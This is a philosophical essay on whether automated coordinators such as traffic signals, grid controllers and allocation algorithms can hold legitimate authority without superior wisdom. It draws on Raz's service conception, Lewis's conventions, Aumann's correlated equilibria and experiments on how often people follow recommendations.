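# AI systems as legitimate coordinators of collective action without superior wisdom

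## Authority, coordination problems and the systems in question

Traffic signals, airport scheduling programs, power-grid controllers and the algorithms that set market prices all steer large numbers of people with little information about any one of them. Each is an automated coordinator, meaning software whose instructions, allocations or prices make many people's actions fit together. Philosophers have argued for centuries about when a government or an official has the right to direct other people. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that the ability to coordinate people can justify authority over them. He was writing about human institutions, and it is unclear how far his argument applies to software.

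The simplest case is a crossing with two drivers, one heading north and one heading east. Either could go first, but if both go they collide, and if both wait, neither gets across. A signal on a timer gives each road a green light in turn, for forty seconds at a time. The signal has no information about which driver is late for work or which has a sick child in the back. It still helps both drivers, but only by giving each a good idea of what the other will do.

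In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described a human version. A bystander steps into a jammed intersection and starts directing traffic. The drivers comply because the jam clears fast enough that even those held back longest get through sooner than they otherwise would. The bystander's directions have "only the power of suggestion", but the drivers need a common source of suggestion and the bystander is the one available. Schelling put the white line down the middle of a road in the same class.

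### Authority and directives

Authority can be theoretical or practical. A theoretical authority gives people reason to believe something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) uses the example of a doctor's diagnosis. An electronic road sign reading "queue ahead" also gives drivers only something to believe. A practical authority gives people duties, or binding reasons to act, by issuing directives, which are instructions that people are to follow because the authority issued them. For example, a legislature that sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour gives drivers a duty to keep to it.

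The force of a directive comes from its source, whatever the merits of the act it requires. At a traffic signal, for example, the law forbids driving north across the junction at one moment and permits it forty seconds later, though only the colour of the light has changed.

A person or body has de facto authority when people generally obey it and believe it is entitled to their obedience, even if they are wrong. Legitimate authority is justified authority, whose directives are in fact binding. Schelling's bystander probably lacks even de facto authority, since the drivers obey without thinking that a stranger in the road is entitled to their obedience. A traffic signal, or else its operator, does have de facto authority. A coordinator's operator is the body that runs it and can change how it works, such as a city's highways department. A coordinator's subjects are the people and firms whose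 actions it directs.

Social scientists often use "legitimate" for whatever people accept. The economist Roger Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, uses "legitimacy" for the factors that lead people to look to one leader for coordination. Most political philosophers mean something that an accepted leader might still lack. The difference between the two senses is easy to miss with traffic signals because nearly everyone accepts them, but that acceptance shows only that they have de facto authority.

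### Coordination problems

A coordination problem is a situation with several workable joint solutions, in which each person wants to do their part in whichever one the others follow. Two drivers approaching each other on an unmarked road face such a problem. Suppose passing safely is worth 1 to each driver and failing to pass is worth 0.

| | Driver B keeps left | Driver B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
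| **Driver A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Driver A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right, because in each case neither driver could do better by changing course alone. Nothing in the table favours either equilibrium, so even a driver with perfect judgement and every fact about the road cannot work out which side to take without knowing which side the other driver will take.

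The philosopher David Lewis gave a stricter definition in *Convention* (1969), requiring that the parties' interests mostly coincide and that the situation contain at least two "proper coordination equilibria". In a coordination equilibrium, nobody would have been better off had any one person, themselves included, acted differently. It is proper if each person would have done worse by switching alone. The drivers' interests at the crossing mostly coincide because, although each would prefer to go first, both would much rather go second than crash.

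In the keep-left table, keeping left is the better choice if a driver is more than 50 per cent confident that the other will do so. The required confidence is higher where mistakes do more harm. Lewis gives a case in which a bolder option yields 3 if the partner matches it and −26 if not, while a safer option yields 1 if matched and 0 otherwise. If the chooser is 80 per cent confident that the partner will take the bolder option, that option has an expected payoff of −2.8 and the safer one 0.2. The bolder option becomes the better bet only above 90 per cent. Similarly, a driver at a crossing who is only fairly sure that the other will stop is not sure enough to go. A signal is useful because it raises that confidence close to certainty.

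People can sometimes reach the same confidence without help. Schelling asked an informal sample of people to match each other's choices without communicating. When the choice was heads or tails, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. When asked where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York City with no place or time arranged, more than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. (Schelling suspected that people chose the station partly because he had asked them in New Haven, Connecticut.) He called such answers focal points. They are salient, meaning that they stand out, so people expect each other to choose them. A focal point need not be a good answer as long as it is conspicuous and unique. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different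 one.

Precedent is the most ordinary source of salience, and it leads to Lewis's account of convention. A convention is a regularity in how people behave in a recurring coordination problem. Everyone conforms to it, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform provided that the others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out Lewis's fuller definition, which adds that these facts are common knowledge and that some other regularity would have served instead. In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, local telephone calls used to cut out after three minutes, and it became the habit for the original caller to ring back while the other person waited. The habit lasted about a decade, until the cut-offs ended.

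Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on through higher levels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* gives the example of a class in which each student knows that the instructor will be late but has no idea whether the other students know. Similarly, if two drivers at a junction each received a private text message saying who goes first, both would wonder whether the other had read it. A traffic light hanging over the junction removes most of that doubt. Lewis thought that people rarely get past the fourth level.

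Whether a convention creates a duty is a separate question. Lewis observed that American drivers would keep left, with or without a highway patrol, if they expected everyone else to. He also thought that conventions tend to become norms, because a person who breaks one acts against their own preferences and other people's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on convention, the philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that a tendency is not enough, since rational people could keep up one of Lewis's conventions without ever thinking that anyone ought to. That seems right, and it means that everyone could follow a coordinator without anyone having a duty to.

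Conventions also leave some cases unresolved. In many countries drivers at an unmarked junction give way to traffic from the right, which works well for two cars. When four cars arrive together, one from each direction, every driver has somebody on the right, so all four must wait until a signal gets them moving again.

### Collective action problems

In a collective action problem, everyone is better off if everyone cooperates, but each participant gains by not cooperating. The standard model is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Myerson's version, the choices are labelled "friendly" and "aggressive", and the same payoffs apply equally well to two households whose supplier asks them to use less electricity during a shortage.

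| | Household B cuts back | Household B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **Household A cuts back** | 30, 30 | 0, 50 |
| **Household A carries on** | 50, 0 | 20, 20 |

If B cuts back, A gets 50 by carrying on and 30 by cutting back. If B carries on, A gets 20 by carrying on and nothing by cutting back. Each household therefore gains 20 by carrying on, whatever the other does, and reduces the other's payoff by 30. In the only equilibrium, both carry on and get 20 each, although they would get 30 each if both cut back.

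An announcement is not enough to make two households cut back their consumption, because a household that believes the other will comply does best by ignoring the request. Two drivers told to keep left, by contrast, each have every reason to comply if they believe the other will. For the households to cut back, something such as a fine or a higher price has to change the payoffs, or they must expect to deal with each other again, so that selfishness now leads to a worse relationship later.

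Myerson also describes a game that lies between the two. Both players get 50 if both are friendly and 20 if both are aggressive, while an aggressive player who meets a friendly one gets 40 and leaves the other with 0. Each player does best by matching the other, so there are two equilibria, and everybody is better off in the friendly one. Myerson imagines two islands with the same resources and preferences, a rich one where people are friendly and a poor one where they are aggressive. Someone on the poor island who acts friendly gets 0 instead of 20. The islanders may all see which outcome is better and still be unable to reach it until a leader whom everyone recognises shifts their expectations together. Schelling noticed the same difficulty with clocks. A majority that wants to do everything an hour earlier cannot organise it until the legislature changes the clocks.

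So a coordinator can do more than choose between equally good options, such as which side of the road to drive on, and it can do this without punishing anyone. Its suggestions stop working only when a subject who expects everyone else to comply would still gain by defecting. Many real systems face both kinds of problem. A power grid needs its generators to run in step, which is mostly a coordination problem, but in a shortage it also needs people to go without power.

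### The systems

Traffic signals set when traffic from each road may enter a junction. Schedulers determine who or what uses a shared facility, such as a runway, an operating theatre or a computer's processor, and when. Allocators assign scarce resources, such as school places or donor kidneys, based on recorded needs or preferences. Market-clearing algorithms collect bids and offers and compute a price at which the quantity buyers want equals the quantity sellers will supply. Grid controllers send generators new output levels every few seconds to match supply to demand.

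Not all of these systems issue directives. A red light is an order to stop, while a price only changes people's incentives. *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that a competitive market is not a legal system, even though people adjust to its prices and a form of social order results. On the face of it, a pricing algorithm therefore has a weaker claim to practical authority than a traffic signal.

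The systems also differ in where their rules come from. Engineers write the rules of a fixed algorithm, such as the forty-second timer or a signal that stays green until a sensor in the road has detected no car for three seconds. A learned algorithm gets its rules from data. Engineers might have a program try a vast number of signal timings in a traffic simulator and score it on the length of the queues, producing a controller whose rules nobody wrote down. Drivers may not notice the difference, since green means the same thing in both cases, but the operator will when something goes wrong. An engineer can find the line in a written rule that caused a bad result, but usually has to infer how a learned controller works from its behaviour, which may be odd in traffic unlike the traffic it trained on.

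### What "without superior wisdom" means

Some of these coordinators hold a great deal of data. A grid controller, for example, draws on measurements from across a whole network, which no household could gather. This can give it excellent information about how to fit people's aims together. Calling it a coordinator without superior wisdom means only that it need not judge its subjects' aims better than they do. It has no special insight into whether a journey is worth making or a warm house is worth the bill.

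A rough test of whether people need an authority for its superior wisdom is to imagine them becoming wiser. A patient who learned medicine would need a doctor's advice less, but two perfectly wise drivers would need a traffic signal as much as before, because either order of crossing would still work.

The philosopher Yves Simon made a similar point about human authority in a passage quoted in First Things' *Goodness of Authority*. He argued that even intelligent and virtuous people cannot count on agreeing about what to do together, because nobody can know every relevant fact or foresee how things will turn out, and so nobody can prove that one plan is the right one. On this view, the need for authority does not arise from any defect in the people under it. The legal philosopher John Finnis likewise treats authority as a substitute for unanimity in solving coordination problems.

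People still have to make some of the judgements. Somebody decided that the junction needed a signal and that the main road should get the longer green. Whoever scored the learned controller on queue length made a judgement about whose time counts. A coordinator's settings can therefore reflect its operator's opinions about its subjects' goals, even if the coordinator has none of its own.

For Raz, a person has authority over others if they comply better with their own reasons by following its directives than by deciding directly, and a traffic signal seems like it could pass that test. Sceptics question how much deference coordination needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on legal obligation notes that law can solve some problems of cooperation just by supplying information or changing incentives. A traffic signal may do no more than that. Success creates a further difficulty,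 because once everyone uses a coordinator, anyone who leaves it on their own is worse off, even if a different coordinator would be better for all. Can an automated coordinator gain legitimate authority by coordinating well? If so, does it keep that authority once its subjects have no workable alternative?

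## Raz's argument that coordination can justify authority

Raz asks how adults, who ordinarily act on their own judgement, could have a duty to do what someone else says. His answer, which he called the service conception of authority, is that an authority has a right to direct people only insofar as its directives help them act on reasons they already have. He set out this account in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), and later modified parts of it and defended it against critics in *The Problem of Authority* (2006).

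### The parts of the service conception

According to the dependence thesis, an authority should base its directives mainly on reasons that already apply to its subjects. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, uses the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys, such as slides, from the marina. The members presumably want the club to run well, and the board should base its decision about slides mainly on reasons like that one. It can also give some weight to its own needs, such as having a rule that the staff can easily administer.

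Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, reads the dependence thesis as requiring an authority to try to weigh its subjects' reasons itself. A traffic signal on a timer does not do this, though the engineers who set the timer may have. On Kirby's reading, a simple automated coordinator could satisfy the thesis only through its operator.

Under Raz's normal justification thesis, an authority is legitimate if its subjects are likely to comply better with the reasons that apply to them by accepting its directives as binding than by acting on those reasons directly. For Raz, these reasons are facts about what is worth doing, moral as well as self-interested, and people can be wrong about them. A driver's reasons at a junction include getting to work and not killing anybody, even if the driver cares only about getting to work.

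The test compares results for one subject on one matter, so an authority can pass it for some people and fail it for others. Quigley (2023), in *Against Deference to Authority*, cites Raz's example of a pharmacologist, who need not defer to the law about which drugs are safe but may still need to defer on other matters. Raz called passing the test only the "normal" way to justify authority. McBride (2011), in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, points out that Raz regarded it as neither strictly necessary nor strictly sufficient for legitimate authority.

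According to the pre-emption thesis, a legitimate directive gives its subject a reason to do what it requires and what Raz called an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 10 Raz, "Authority and Justification"*, a set of course notes, illustrates this with parents who tell a child not to open the door to strangers. The parents have already considered the child's reasons for and against opening it. A child who added the instruction to those reasons and weighed them all again would count some of them twice and lose the benefit of the parents' better judgment in such matters.

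The exclusion has limits. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a manager's order to do a job one way overrides an employee's objection that another way would be more efficient, but perhaps not the objection that the job is dangerous. Similarly, a red light excludes being late as a reason to go, but not the need to get out of the path of a runaway lorry.

When an authority coordinates people, pre-emption also lets everyone act safely on the assumption that the others will comply, as Quigley notes. Suppose one driver in ten treated a red light as one consideration among many, and drove through it whenever the meeting they were late for seemed important enough. Drivers with a green light could then be only 90 per cent confident that the crossing traffic would stop. In Lewis's example of the bolder and safer options, the bolder one stopped being worth the risk at that level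 of confidence.

The independence condition limits authority to matters on which acting well is more important than deciding for oneself. Raz thought that people partly create their own lives through their choices, so it may be better for someone to choose their own career even if a placement algorithm would choose a better one. The order in which cars cross a junction is hardly that kind of choice, so a traffic signal can easily satisfy the condition. A program that decided where drivers should go probably could not.

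Finally, subjects must be able to know that the authority passes the test. Raz argued that people cannot reliably benefit from following an authority unless they can form reliable beliefs about who has authority.

### Which grounds need better judgement

Himma (2006), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right*, summarises the normal justification thesis as a comparison between following an authority's directives and following one's own judgements. The thesis compares only how well the subject does in each case, so it does not require the authority to have better judgement, although the article's title suggests that it does. In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz gave five reasons why a subject might do better by obeying.

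| Why the subject does better by obeying | Does the authority need better judgement? |
|---|---|
| The authority is wiser | Yes |
| It has a steadier will and is less open to bias or temptation | It needs more reliable judgement, though not more knowledge |
| Trying to act on the reasons directly defeats itself, so an indirect strategy works better | Sometimes, if finding the strategy takes skill |
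| Deciding for oneself costs too much time, money or worry | No, if its decisions are about as good |
| It can achieve something that the subject has reason to achieve but cannot achieve alone | No |

Coordination belongs mainly in the last row. Every driver has reason to want traffic to flow in an orderly way, but no driver can bring this about alone. A traffic signal can do it if drivers generally follow the signal. Raz thought a political authority could hardly be legitimate unless people generally obeyed it, because so much of the case for having one rests on solving coordination problems and prisoner's dilemmas.

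According to MIT OpenCourseWare notes, Raz suggested four ways in which law can make a difference, even though the dependence thesis might seem to imply that directives based on existing reasons would change nothing. An authority can act partly on reasons of its own, such as bureaucratic efficiency. A directive can settle a choice that existing reasons leave open, such as the exact speed limit on a road. An authority can establish and maintain a useful convention, such as the rule of the road. It can also help people out of a prisoner's dilemma, for which the notes cite Australia's voting law. None of this requires the authority to judge people's aims better than they do themselves. However, escaping a prisoner's dilemma usually takes some power to change the payoffs, which a timetable or a coloured light lacks.

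### Recognising a shared problem

In "Facing Up" (1989), a reply to several critics, including the legal philosophers Donald Regan and Leslie Green, Raz added to the argument. He suggested that a central part of what governments contribute is helping people recognise coordination problems as well as solve them. As game theorists define it, people are in a coordination problem only if they all want to coordinate and their situation, including that wish, is common knowledge among them. Before they can solve the problem, they must therefore mutually recognise that they share it, which is itself a coordination problem. Regan (1990) reports Raz's addition in *Reasons, Authority, and the Meaning of "Obey"* and calls it "absolutely right".

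On a single-lane bridge with a blind bend at each end, a driver heading north cannot see one heading south, and may not know that they need to agree on anything. Even a driver who knows the road cannot be sure that the one coming the other way knows it. Traffic lights at both ends show each driver that the bridge takes one direction at a time and that drivers at the other end have a light too. The lights also settle who goes first, but that would be little use to drivers who thought they had the bridge to themselves.

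Regan had met the same difficulty in an earlier book, while trying to specify a procedure for people to cooperate for the general good. What Regan called the procedure's "repellent complexity" came entirely from the need for would-be cooperators to identify one another. In practice, when many people are involved, they may not need to identify one another perfectly.

An automated coordinator can therefore do more than choose between solutions, such as driving on the left or the right. It can also detect that people need to coordinate. Suppose a dozen households on a street plug in their electric cars at six in the evening, and each sees only its own car. A grid controller that receives measurements from the local transformer can detect that the twelve cars together are overloading it. If the households knew this, they would have good reason to take turns, since nobody needs a full battery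 before morning. Without the controller, or an engineer with the same measurements, they would not know that they needed to coordinate.

According to Regan, Raz accepted that people may justifiably ignore a practice that a government tries to introduce if it does not catch on. For example, if half the street's households ignored the charging schedule and the transformer failed anyway, the others would have no reason to keep to their slots. Regan, who thinks that such directives matter only because they change what stands out to people, regards this concession as close to a surrender.

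### Darwall's financial adviser

The philosopher Stephen Darwall objected that the normal justification thesis would give authority to people who plainly have none. In an example that McBride quotes, Darwall has reasons to provide for his retirement and would act on them better by following a financial expert's directives than by choosing investments himself. The expert seems to pass Raz's test, yet Darwall has no duty to obey her and she has no right to his obedience. Darwall's theory ties such duties to accountability between people, but the example does not depend on that theory.

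Raz (2010), in *On Respect, Authority & Neutrality*, agreed that the expert has no practical authority but denied that she passes the test. She has theoretical authority, so if she names a pension fund, Darwall should accept her expert opinion that it is the one to choose. Once he believes this, she no longer knows better than he does which fund to buy. He can buy it because it is a good fund, and her directive adds nothing to that reason.

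According to Raz, an instruction fails the test when the only reason to think it correct is that it expresses an expert's view of what is good to do, and she would hold that view whether or not she issued the instruction. His main examples of instructions that avoid this problem were those that coordinate people and those that make vague boundaries precise.

McBride takes the reply to show that the test fails on a given matter if the authority and the subject know equally much about it once the instruction has arrived. McBride does not explain why a law about which side of the road to use is different. Taken literally, the principle would deprive the legislature of authority too, since a driver who has read that everyone must keep left knows the correct side as well as any legislator. The explanation must lie in what there was to know beforehand. The fund was already a good investment before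 the expert named it, whereas keeping left became correct only when the legislature chose it and drivers could expect one another to comply.

Authority can also settle vague boundaries. Everyone has reason to slow down near a school, but that reason does not distinguish 20 miles an hour from 21. A limit of 20 gives drivers and police a single number to go by. Choosing a number closer to 20 than to 60 takes a little judgement, but within the acceptable range there is nothing further for an expert to know.

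If Raz is right, coordination is a firmer ground for practical authority than expertise. People who trust an expert come to believe what the expert believes, and can then act on that belief without treating the advice as an order. Drivers would still depend on the traffic signal even if they were wiser. This is slightly awkward for Raz, whose 1986 list of grounds for authority began with superior wisdom. McBride does not read Raz's reply as a concession, but it is hard to see when wisdom alone would justify practical authority if subjects can always come to believe what a directive tells them and act on that belief. Some of the other grounds are easier to defend, since a gambler who believes the advice to stay out of casinos may still need somebody with a steadier will to enforce it.

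Quigley draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that coordination cannot justify authority unless the authority also has expertise. A tyranny can coordinate people by harsh punishment, and a state with a powerful enough ideology can get its citizens to coordinate freely on evil ends, but neither has legitimate authority. The examples are convincing, but they do not show that legitimate authority requires expertise. As Quigley acknowledges, the normal justification thesis measures authority against the moral reasons people really have. The better citizens coordinate on persecuting a minority, the less they comply with those reasons. That state needs a decent purpose, and a traffic signal serves one, getting people across a junction unhurt, without any expertise.

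Quigley also objects that, on Raz's account, authority varies from person to person, while everyone benefits from coordination. But if everyone at a junction does better by obeying the signal, Raz's test gives it authority over all of them, even though it may have none over an ambulance crew. The objection has more force against states, which decide on drug safety and pensions as well as traffic rules. Raz described expertise and coordination as "inextricably mixed" in political authority.

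### How much judgement a coordinator needs

Whether a coordinator needs superior wisdom depends on which part of the work it does. Issuing a workable signal takes almost no judgement. A timer can run the traffic lights at a crossroads, provided that the lights are easy to see and never show green to both roads at once.

Detecting that people need coordination takes more, though mostly information. The grid controller in the charging example needs measurements from the transformer but no insight into why anyone drives. Detection also takes some judgement, because people can share a difficulty without having a coordination problem. If the street has too little electricity for all twelve cars even when they take turns, a schedule will not solve the problem, and somebody has to go without. An engineer can also see a need for coordination where there is none. MIT OpenCourseWare mentions a stop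 sign in the desert, which nobody has much reason to obey.

Judgement matters most in choosing a good solution. Suppose a junction's lights run on an 80-second cycle, and that 20 cars a minute arrive on the main road and 4 on the side road. If each road gets 40 seconds of green, half the cars meet a red light and wait 20 seconds on average, so the average wait over all cars is 10 seconds (ignoring the time a queue takes to clear). If the main road gets 60 seconds instead, its average wait falls to 2.5 seconds and the side road's rises to 22.5. The total wait for the cars that arrive in a minute drops from 240 seconds to 140. Main-road drivers would call the new timing better, but before anyone can call it better overall because it cuts the total wait, somebody has to decide that the total is what matters.

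Raz's test compares following a traffic signal with what drivers would achieve by acting directly on their own reasons, so a signal can pass without having the best timing. At a busy crossing that would otherwise be gridlocked, it would pass easily. At a quiet crossing where side-road drivers already give way without trouble, a badly timed signal could fail. So a coordinator can have authority without superior wisdom when any of the solutions it might choose would be much better than none. The more those solutions differ in quality, the more its authority depends on somebody's judgement, often the operator's.

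Even a well-chosen solution will be wrong for someone. Quigley imagines a government that reasonably divides its territory into districts during a pandemic and restricts travel between them. One person has a sick relative a few streets away, across a boundary, who is not getting proper care. That person can see that the rule does harm in this case without knowing any epidemiology. But the government had to draw the boundary somewhere, and it could not have coordinated anyone by deciding each journey separately. Quigley quotes Raz's 2006 view that people should conform even when a legitimate authority makes a mistake, but thinks they would do better to obey the law out of habit while staying alert for signs that they should stop and think. That seems closer to how sensible people treat a red light when they have a bleeding passenger and the road is empty. It also weakens the assurance that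 made pre-emption useful, since drivers have to trust that others will not reconsider the rules too often.

### Knowing that a coordinator passes the test

People who rely on an expert often lack the knowledge to check the expert. A coordinator is easier to check, because its subjects mainly need to see that other people comply. A driver can find out whether others obey a traffic signal by watching the junction for five minutes. Their widespread obedience is evidence that the signal works, and it is also a large part of what makes obeying it sensible, whereas an adviser's popularity is at best a sign that the advice is good.

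Kirby finds passages where Raz requires subjects to believe reliably that an authority qualifies, and others that suggest they need not. If belief is required, Kirby holds that subjects need only agree, if asked, that the authority satisfies the conditions, and be able to confirm this by an inquiry suited to the importance of the matter. Most drivers could probably do this for a traffic signal without knowing the conditions by name.

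Placani doubts that people can often know as much as Raz requires. They may have grounds to act as if an authority were legitimate, but not to believe that it is. They may be unable to compare the value of acting well with the value of deciding for themselves, and "acting well" may be too vague for them to tell whether they are doing it more. These doubts matter little at a junction, where people care little about choosing their own turn and can easily recognise a crash. They matter more when a system allocates school places. Parents know when their child gets their third choice, but they cannot tell whether other families stated their preferences honestly or which school a different system would have given them.

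Other people's compliance with a coordinator is also evidence only about whether following it is better than acting without it. Drivers who see everyone stop at a red light do not learn whether a different timing would halve their wait, or whether the highways department lengthened the main road's green light as a favour to a resident.

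## How a signal with no judgement can improve what people do

Game theorists can calculate how much a signal helps the people who follow it and when they would do better to ignore it. The method comes from the mathematician Robert Aumann, whose *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (1974) let players base their choices on random events outside the game, such as a coin toss. In some games this made every player better off than choosing independently, even though a coin toss carries no information about what anyone wants.

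### A game of Chicken

Two cars meet on a narrow lane. Each driver can yield, by slowing down and pulling onto the verge, or keep going. If both yield, they squeeze past each other with little delay. If only one yields, that driver has to stop while the other barely slows down. If neither yields, they crash. Game theorists call this Chicken, and the payoffs below come from Aumann's *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987).

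| | Driver B yields | Driver B goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver A yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Driver A goes** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Without a signal, each driver might choose at random. If B yields two times in three, A can expect 6 × ⅔ + 2 × ⅓ = 4⅔ from yielding and 7 × ⅔ = 4⅔ from going. Neither choice is better for A, so A may as well yield two times in three too, which puts B in the same position. This is an equilibrium in which each driver expects 4⅔ and they crash one time in nine.

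Now suppose both drivers can see a coin toss. On heads A yields and B goes, and on tails they swap. Neither gains by disobeying, since a driver who goes out of turn gets 0 instead of 2, and one who yields out of turn gets 6 instead of 7. The coin prevents every crash, but each driver averages only 4.5, slightly less than by gambling. The drivers also never both yield, which is the outcome with the highest total.

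A three-sided coin with a side for "both yield" would not help. If that side came up, each driver would know that the other was about to yield, and would gain 1 by going. If both reasoned this way, they would crash.

Aumann's solution is to tell each driver less. A device picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability one third, and sends each driver only their own instruction. A driver told to go can infer that the other was told to yield, because the device never sends "go" to both. Going is then worth 7 and yielding 6. For a driver told to yield, the other is equally likely to have been told to yield or to go, so obeying is worth (6 + 2) ÷ 2 = 4 on average and disobeying (7 + 0) ÷ 2 = 3.5. Neither driver gains by disobeying, and each can expect (6 + 2 + 7) ÷ 3 = 5.

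No public coin can give both drivers that much. Both drivers see how a public coin lands, so each result has to lead to an equilibrium that they would keep to. The best such arrangement that treats them equally is worth 4.67 to each driver. The private device does better because a driver told to yield can't rule out that the other car won't stop.

### The obedience condition

A pattern of recommendations that nobody gains by disobeying while the others obey is a correlated equilibrium. For two players, Aumann's condition for the first player is:

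Σₖ p(j, k) × u(j, k) ≥ Σₖ p(j, k) × u(q, k)

Here j is the action the device recommends to the first player, k is the action it recommends to the second, and q is any other action open to the first player. The device recommends the pair (j, k) with probability p(j, k). The first player's payoff is u(j, k) when both obey and u(q, k) when the first player switches to q and the second obeys. The symbol Σₖ means the sum over every possible k. The inequality must hold for every j and q, and a matching one must hold for the second player.

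For a driver who gets "yield", the left side is ⅓ × 6 + ⅓ × 2 = 8⁄3, and the right side is ⅓ × 7 + ⅓ × 0 = 7⁄3. Dividing both by ⅔, the probability of getting "yield", gives the 4 and 3.5 above.

The device only makes a random draw, which takes no judgement, but somebody has to choose the odds. If the chance of "both yield" rose from a third to a half, each driver would average 5.25, and a driver told to yield would do equally well by obeying or disobeying. If the chance rose any further, that driver would do better by disobeying. An operator who wanted the full 5.25 would therefore have to know quite precisely how much drivers dislike waiting and crashing. With equal odds, the operator only has to know that going out of turn hurts a driver more if the other car is coming than it helps if the other car has stopped, and with the public coin, the operator can know even less.

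Keeping the messages private also makes the signal harder to check. Drivers can check an ordinary traffic signal by watching the junction, but a driver who gets private messages has to trust what the operator says about the odds, and an operator who secretly favoured one driver could hide it for some time. Users of a navigation app that sends each of them a different route are in much the same position.

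The condition also doesn't guarantee that anyone will obey. If each driver expects the other to ignore the device, ignoring it is the best response. Even partial disobedience matters. In Aumann's game, going is the better choice only if the other driver will yield more than two times in three, so a driver who gets "go" relies on the other to obey at least that often. A driver who gets "yield" needs much less obedience from the other. Experiments can measure how often people do obey.

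### A spinner and a leader

*Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* (McAdams and Nadler, 2003) examines whether law can change behaviour just by pointing to an outcome, apart from any punishment or respect for the lawmaker. In the experiment, 95 students played a version of Chicken called Hawk-Dove for about nine rounds, with a new anonymous partner each time. If both players yielded, they got $1 each. If only one yielded, that player got nothing and the other got $2. If both insisted, they lost $1 each. Players of this game would average $1 a round by following a public coin toss that decides who yields, compared with 50 cents if each independently chose at random with even odds.

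One group played without any signal. In a second group, the experimenter spun a spinner in front of everybody before each round, and it landed on one of the two outcomes in which one player yields. In a third group, a participant chosen by lottery wrote the recommendation on a blackboard, and in a fourth, the participant who had scored best on a quiz about a recent election wrote it. The three groups that received a signal were told they were free to ignore it. The "leaders" in the third and fourth groups were secretly copying the spinner's sequence, so their advice was no better than the spinner's.

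| Source of the recommendation | Choices that matched it |
|---|---|
| None (matches by chance) | 51% |
| Spinner | 65% |
| Leader chosen by lottery | 74% |
| Leader chosen by quiz | 76% |

The spinner had a clear effect. The quiz winner did significantly better than the spinner, but the differences between the lottery winner and the spinner, and between the two leaders, could have been chance. People were somewhat more willing to follow a person than a spinner, even though knowing the results of a primary election doesn't qualify someone to decide who should give way.

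Afterwards, the players rated the fairness of their partners' choices on a seven-point scale. Choices that matched the recommendation averaged 5.3, and choices that went against it averaged 4.5. Players thought it especially unfair for a partner to insist when the recommendation was to yield. A few rounds with a spinner apparently gave them a sense of whose turn it was.

### Doubts about other people

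The spinner worked like the public coin. In *Recommended play and correlated equilibria*, Cason and Sharma (2007) tested private recommendations in a game where gambling was worth 20.4 to each player and following the device was worth 31.1. Players followed the recommendations about 80 per cent of the time. Cason and Sharma took this as a sign of reluctance and looked for the reason. Players may have disliked losing out to a partner, or they may have doubted that the partner would obey.

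To find out why people had been reluctant to follow recommendations, Cason and Sharma had players face robots that always followed theirs. The players then followed their own recommendations too. They did so even when the robot's winnings went to another person, so envy or a taste for fairness could hardly explain the earlier reluctance. People had doubted that others would follow their recommendations. If everyone trusts everyone else to follow a signal, it needs very little else to be worth following.

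A later experiment fits the same explanation. *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices* (Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2024) set payoffs so that, if the partner obeyed, a player gained as much by following "go" as by following "yield". Players still followed 75 per cent of private recommendations to yield but only 65 per cent of those to go, according to a survey by Forges and Ray (2024), *'Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies'*. With those payoffs, going is worthwhile only if the partner yields more than three-quarters of the time. Partners yielded almost exactly that often, so the players' caution looks reasonable.

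### Good and bad recommendations

People might follow recommendations out of politeness to the experimenter, or because a high payoff attracts them. *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2010) tested this with 192 people, mostly students at the University of Pittsburgh. They played 40 rounds of Chicken with changing partners, 20 with private recommendations and 20 without. Each player got 7 if both yielded and 0 if neither did. If only one yielded, that player got 3 and the other got 9. In the equilibrium where both players choose at random, each would average 5.4. The instructions gave the odds of each pair of recommendations and explained that following them was optional, and a quiz checked that everyone had understood.

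Each group got recommendations from one of four devices. "Good" recommendations were like Aumann's. The coin picked one player to yield. "Bad" recommendations sometimes sent both players into a crash but still met the obedience condition. "Very good" recommendations usually told both players to yield, which would have paid best if everyone had obeyed. But a player told to yield could expect 8 by disobeying and about 6.6 by obeying.

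| Recommendations | Both yield | One yields | Crash | Payoff if all obey | Followed | Expected if ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 33% | 67% | 0% | 6.3 | 73% | 53% |
| Coin | 0% | 100% | 0% | 6.0 | 67% | 50% |
| Bad | 0% | 80% | 20% | 4.8 | 54% | 48% |
| Very good | 80% | 20% | 0% | 6.8 | 60% | 58% |

The last column shows how often choices would have matched the recommendations by chance. People followed the good recommendations and the coin much more often than that. But they were not simply trying to please anybody, because they followed the very good recommendations barely more often than chance would predict, and the rate at which they followed them had fallen to 51 per cent by the last five rounds.

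Obeying the bad recommendations was the best response to a partner who obeyed. But partners did not always obey, and going is the better choice in this game only if the partner yields more than 60 per cent of the time. Under the good recommendations, a player told to go always had a partner told to yield, who obeyed nearly three-quarters of the time. Under the bad ones, a third of the players told to go had partners who were told the same. Given how often players obeyed each message, the partners of players told to go yielded just under 60 per cent of the time overall, so following "go" was not worthwhile. A bad correlated equilibrium can exist in theory, but it tolerates much less disobedience than a good one.

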